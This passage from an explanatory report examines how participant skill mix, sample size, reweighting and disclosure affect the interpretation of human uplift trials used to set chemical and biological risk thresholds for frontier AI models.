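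Researchers can also group participants by their skill with language models. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

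The right figure for the threshold actor can therefore change even if the model doesn't. Suppose practised users gain 20 points and new users gain 5. If 40% of the people the threshold describes are practised users, their average gain is 11 points. If that share rises to 80% in a few years, the average becomes 17. A study measures how well people use AI today, while a decision to release a model may depend on how well they will use it after several years of practice. Another interviewee complained that people often confuse the two.

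### Gains and scores

A developer can compare a threshold with either the gain over the control group or the score participants reach with the model. Overqualified participants can push these two results in opposite directions, as these invented scores out of 100 show.

| Cohort | Score without the model | Score with the model | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 20 | 50 | 30 | 2.5 |
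| Half novices, half graduates | 40 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 1.6 |
| Graduates only | 60 | 75 | 15 | 1.25 |

Suppose the threshold actor is a novice, and the developer will strengthen its safeguards if the gain reaches 25 points. A study of novices would trigger the rule, but the mixed cohort would not, so recruiting graduates would hide a real danger. If the rule instead requires a score of at least 60 with the model, the mixed cohort would trigger it but the novices would not, so the developer would respond to a false alarm.

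The graduates in this example gain less because they have less to learn. That is plausible but not certain, since OpenAI's experts gained more than its students. If skilled people gain more, overqualified participants raise both the gain and the score, making a false alarm more likely under either rule. A developer can't assume that recruiting people with too much training is the cautious choice.

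Readers need the average scores of both groups to interpret the ratio between them. A ratio of 1.6 could come from a rise from 5 to 8, which may be harmless, or from 50 to 80, which may not be.

### When does a null result carry over?

A null result is one with no clear difference between the people with the model and those without it. If a study of skilled people produces a null result, how well they did determines whether we can conclude that the model wouldn't help less skilled people either.

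Assume, as in the argument about Anthropic's PhD-level biologists, that people with less training never outscore people with more training when both have the same model, task and time. Then

less skilled people's gain ≤ skilled people's score with the model − less skilled people's score without it

This formula doesn't include skilled people's gain, so if they gain nothing, that doesn't by itself limit how much others gain. In the invented results below, less skilled people would score 5 out of 100 without the model.

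| Skilled cohort's score without the model | Skilled cohort's score with the model | Largest possible gain for less skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 45 | 45 | 40 |
| 90 | 90 | 85 |

All three are null results. When the skilled cohort scores 8 with or without the model, the task is too hard for everyone, so the null result also applies to beginners. When it scores 90 either way, the participants already knew what to do. The model might still be able to teach a beginner, so the null result isn't evidence that beginners would get no uplift. In the middle case, the model might raise a beginner from 5 to 45, and whether that matters depends on the developer's rule.

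The conclusion also holds only for the version of the model tested. Even if skilled people fail with the safeguards on, beginners might succeed with a helpful-only version.

A null result in a less skilled cohort is even weaker evidence about a more skilled one, because the less skilled participants may have been unable to use good advice. That could explain why the median score was zero with both models in the trial of non-scientists described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

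### How many participants does a study need?

A null result is also less informative when the study is small. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that its comparison of two groups of ten is not statistically significant.

For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

smallest effect = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/*n*) standard deviations

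A standard deviation measures how much scores vary within a group. The value 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which checks only for improvement, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of passing that test. The formula uses the normal distribution as an approximation, so it slightly overstates the sensitivity of very small studies.

A similar calculation applies to absolute success. If nobody in a group of *n* succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the 95% confidence level.

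| People per group | Study with groups of about this size | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Success rate still possible if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Anthropic's smallest groups, May 2025 | 1.24 standard deviations | 31% |
| 10 | Reflection's Beam trial | 1.11 | 26% |
| 25 | OpenAI's 2024 study | 0.70 | 11% |
| 45 | Amazon's planning trial | 0.52 | 6% |
| 77 | Active Site's wet-lab study | 0.40 | 4% |

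An effect of 1.24 standard deviations is very large and would put the average person with the model ahead of about 89% of the control group. An effect of 0.70 would put them ahead of about 76%. Both effect sizes are for one uncorrected comparison, so studies that correct for many comparisons, as OpenAI's and Amazon's did, need larger effects or more people.

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A study with 110 participants split into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.47 standard deviations.

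Strict recruitment criteria make it harder to get enough participants. Fewer than 8% of the people Gupta and colleagues invited became usable participants, and the researchers had to divide them among four types of weapon and three groups. If a stricter rule halved the size of each group, the smallest detectable effect would rise by about 41%. For groups that started with 45 people, it would rise from 0.52 to about 0.74 standard deviations.

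Cost has a similar effect. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. A developer that needs recent PhDs from leading universities has the same problem and may have to choose between a few suitable people and many less suitable ones.

A stricter rule has one statistical advantage, because similar people tend to get similar scores. If halving the cohort also reduces the standard deviation of scores by 29%, the study can still detect the same difference in points. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers sometimes choose narrower samples for this reason, although these may be less representative.

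Adding participants to a study reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from having the wrong mix of people. A study with 10,000 participants from the wrong population would give a precise estimate, but only for that population.

### Reweighting the results

Researchers can instead admit people with a wide range of skills, calculate the uplift for each skill group, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the actors the threshold describes rather than its share of the study's participants. Different developers could then use the same data for different thresholds. For example, Anthropic could give graduates more weight for CB-1 than Amazon would for its non-subject matter expert.

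The adjustment makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on whichever people are scarce in the sample. If scores vary by a similar amount within every skill group, the effective number of people in each arm of the study is

effective number = *n* ÷ Σ (*a*² / *s*)

Suppose each arm of a study has 50 people, of whom 80% are undergraduates and 20% are graduates, but the threshold actor has the opposite mix. Reweighting the sample to match that mix multiplies the variance of each arm's average by 0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 = 3.25, so the 50 people provide only as much information as about 15 with the right mix. The smallest detectable effect rises from 0.50 to about 0.90 standard deviations.

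Analyzing only a subgroup of a trial can leave too few participants to detect any but large effects. In Active Site's trial, the participants with a bachelor's or master's degree included 15 in the group with models and seven in the group without. An analysis of only these participants would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.14 standard deviations. That is slightly larger than the effect a trial with ten people in each group could detect with the same probability.

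Reweighting also can't produce a result for people the study excluded, because their share *s* is zero and the formula divides by *s*. Amazon's biological groups contained nobody with a completed biology degree, so no adjustment can turn those results into an estimate for biology graduates.

### What a study needs to disclose

A reader needs the three quantities in the error formula to check whether participants match the threshold actor. The description of the threshold actor gives a rough idea of *a*, the participants' actual training gives *s*, and the results at each level of training give *u*. An entry rule alone gives none of these, because it doesn't show which eligible people took part.

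*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed standard for reporting this kind of information. Researchers from METR, SecureBio and other organisations wrote it after consulting 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It counts a developer's report as detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if the report meets all 28 criteria.

The first version of the STREAM standard covers benchmarks, which a model takes by itself, and not uplift studies. When developers compare a model's score with that of human experts, STREAM requires them to report the number of experts and their qualifications. For full credit, they must also explain how they recruited the experts and disclose anything likely to have biased the sample, such as recruiting everyone from one research group.

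The standard includes a sample description of an invented panel of 15 experts. In fewer than 150 words, it gives their fields, years of experience and recruitment channels, and discloses that 13 of the 15 work in the United States. None of this would help anyone build a weapon, so security is a weak reason for omitting such details.

An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who had run them. Under this advice, researchers should explain what criteria they used for terms such as "novice" and how they found participants. They should also report participants' ages, education, previous experience in chemistry or biology, experience with AI and any training they received, as well as whether the model's safeguards were on and which effects the study was too small to detect.

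The advice covers *s* well but not results at each level of training, so a reader could learn that 40% of the participants were overqualified and still not know how much they changed the overall result. Developers could report these results in a short table, although in a very small study they might have to combine levels to protect participants' privacy.

The next table shows how much of this information four studies made public.

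| Study | Entry rule | Participants' actual training | Results by level of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Partly, with a median age and a remark about the students' education | Separate results for experts and students |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No | No | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly, with an estimate for prior biology experience in one task |

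Hong and colleagues, who wrote up Active Site's trial, came closest to giving readers the information they need. They reported that participants received a bonus for completing the study and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. A reader can therefore rule out poor attendance as the main reason for the low success rates. Active Site could be more open than most developers because its laboratory tasks were harmless, but a developer could publish the same facts about participants in a weapons planning trial without revealing the task.

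A reader has to compare participants' equipment, as well as their education, with the threshold actor's. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a study's equipment must suit the threat it represents. A trial about a lone, unsophisticated attacker would be unrealistic if participants needed expensive software or powerful computers.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take a more general approach in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They start from four kinds of validity that researchers in other fields use to judge experiments, and add a principle of transparency, repeatability and verification. A mismatch mainly threatens external validity, meaning whether a result holds for people outside the study.

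### Clues in the scores

Even when developers disclose little about participants, a reader can sometimes detect a mismatch from the control group's score. If supposed novices working without a model score as well as known experts on the same task, then probably either the participants are not novices or the task needs little expertise. Either explanation makes the result less relevant to a novice threshold.

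This check needs a comparison group that did the same task under the same scoring rules. The control group in Anthropic's May 2025 trial averaged 25%, but Anthropic published no results for biology graduates or PhDs on that task. The average could come from capable beginners on a moderately hard task or trained biologists on a very hard one.

The spread of scores is another clue. If the control group's scores fall into two clusters, the cohort may contain two kinds of people, and the average may describe neither. Developers usually publish averages, sometimes with a margin of error, so readers rarely see the spread. A chart with one dot per participant would show it.

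These clues can only suggest a mismatch, because they can have other causes. A high control score might come from one excellent web page that everyone found, and scores might form two clusters because half the group misunderstood an instruction. To confirm or rule out a mismatch, a reader would still need to know who took part.

### Outside assessments

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, covers the biological tests of eight developers. Ho and Berg found that, apart from public benchmarks, developers described most tests too briefly for readers to know what they measured. Even for the developers that had shared the most, the reviewers had to take the results largely on trust.

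Ho and Berg accept that developers have to keep some details secret, but they also found that developers had left out details that would not help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores. Their main example was Anthropic's planning trial, where they could not make sense of a fivefold uplift threshold when the control group had scored 25%. Participants' education is a similar detail, because it matters a great deal for interpreting the result and a summary of it is safe to publish.

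They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, since the available tests could not rule out the danger. Poor disclosure matters more when a developer uses a null result to argue that a model is safe, because readers then have to trust that the participants who failed resembled the actors of concern.

The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial, writing "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. OpenAI and Meta had both published trials in 2024, so the comparison probably covers only recent models. In its entry for Anthropic, the Institute didn't assess whether the participants matched the actor in Anthropic's policy.

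In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for having no human uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment. But Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a virology trial with PhD-level experts, so the institute had probably assessed earlier models. The institute published a newer edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July 2026.

An index that gives developers credit just for running a trial could encourage uninformative ones. It would credit a developer that tested eight badly matched people, but not one that decided against such a trial because it would be uninformative. An assessor could avoid this by giving credit for a large enough sample and for participants who match the threshold actor, though developers would first have to disclose the sample size and who took part.

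Gupta and colleagues write that no single model report met STREAM's criteria. This is limited evidence about uplift studies because the comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), examines only the benchmarks in three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed.

### Developers' responses

Developers have said little in public about whether their participants match their thresholds. One of the few direct statements is OpenAI's admission that its 2024 students were more educated than expected. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people for interviews, and 16 agreed. Only one worked at an AI company, though the researchers tried repeatedly to reach others. They think the low number is more likely due to restrictions on what staff can disclose than to AI companies not being involved in uplift studies.

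The gaps also frustrated their interviewees. One said of developers' model cards that "it's often very difficult to know what was actually done on an uplift study", including whether participants had a day or a week. The interviewees may not be typical, since most worked at American universities or research institutes. RAND published an earlier version of the paper in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in a series that may not have had formal peer review.

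Three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be published, because of security or commercial concerns. If studies that find large uplift are more likely to stay secret, the public record will make models look less helpful to attackers than they are. Readers can't correct for this with the reweighting formula, since they don't know the missing studies exist.

Developers show some signs of becoming more open. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. A similar survey could include questions about study participants' training without waiting for the next system card, although the answers would still come from the developers.

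For details that are too sensitive to publish, STREAM recommends that developers share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in their report. The same arrangement would work for data about participants. The independent body could see each participant's degrees and scores without names, calculate the uplift for those who fit the threshold, and publish only the result and the number of people it is based on. It would need every participant's records, including those of people who dropped out, because a developer that chose which records to share could make a poor match look like a good one.
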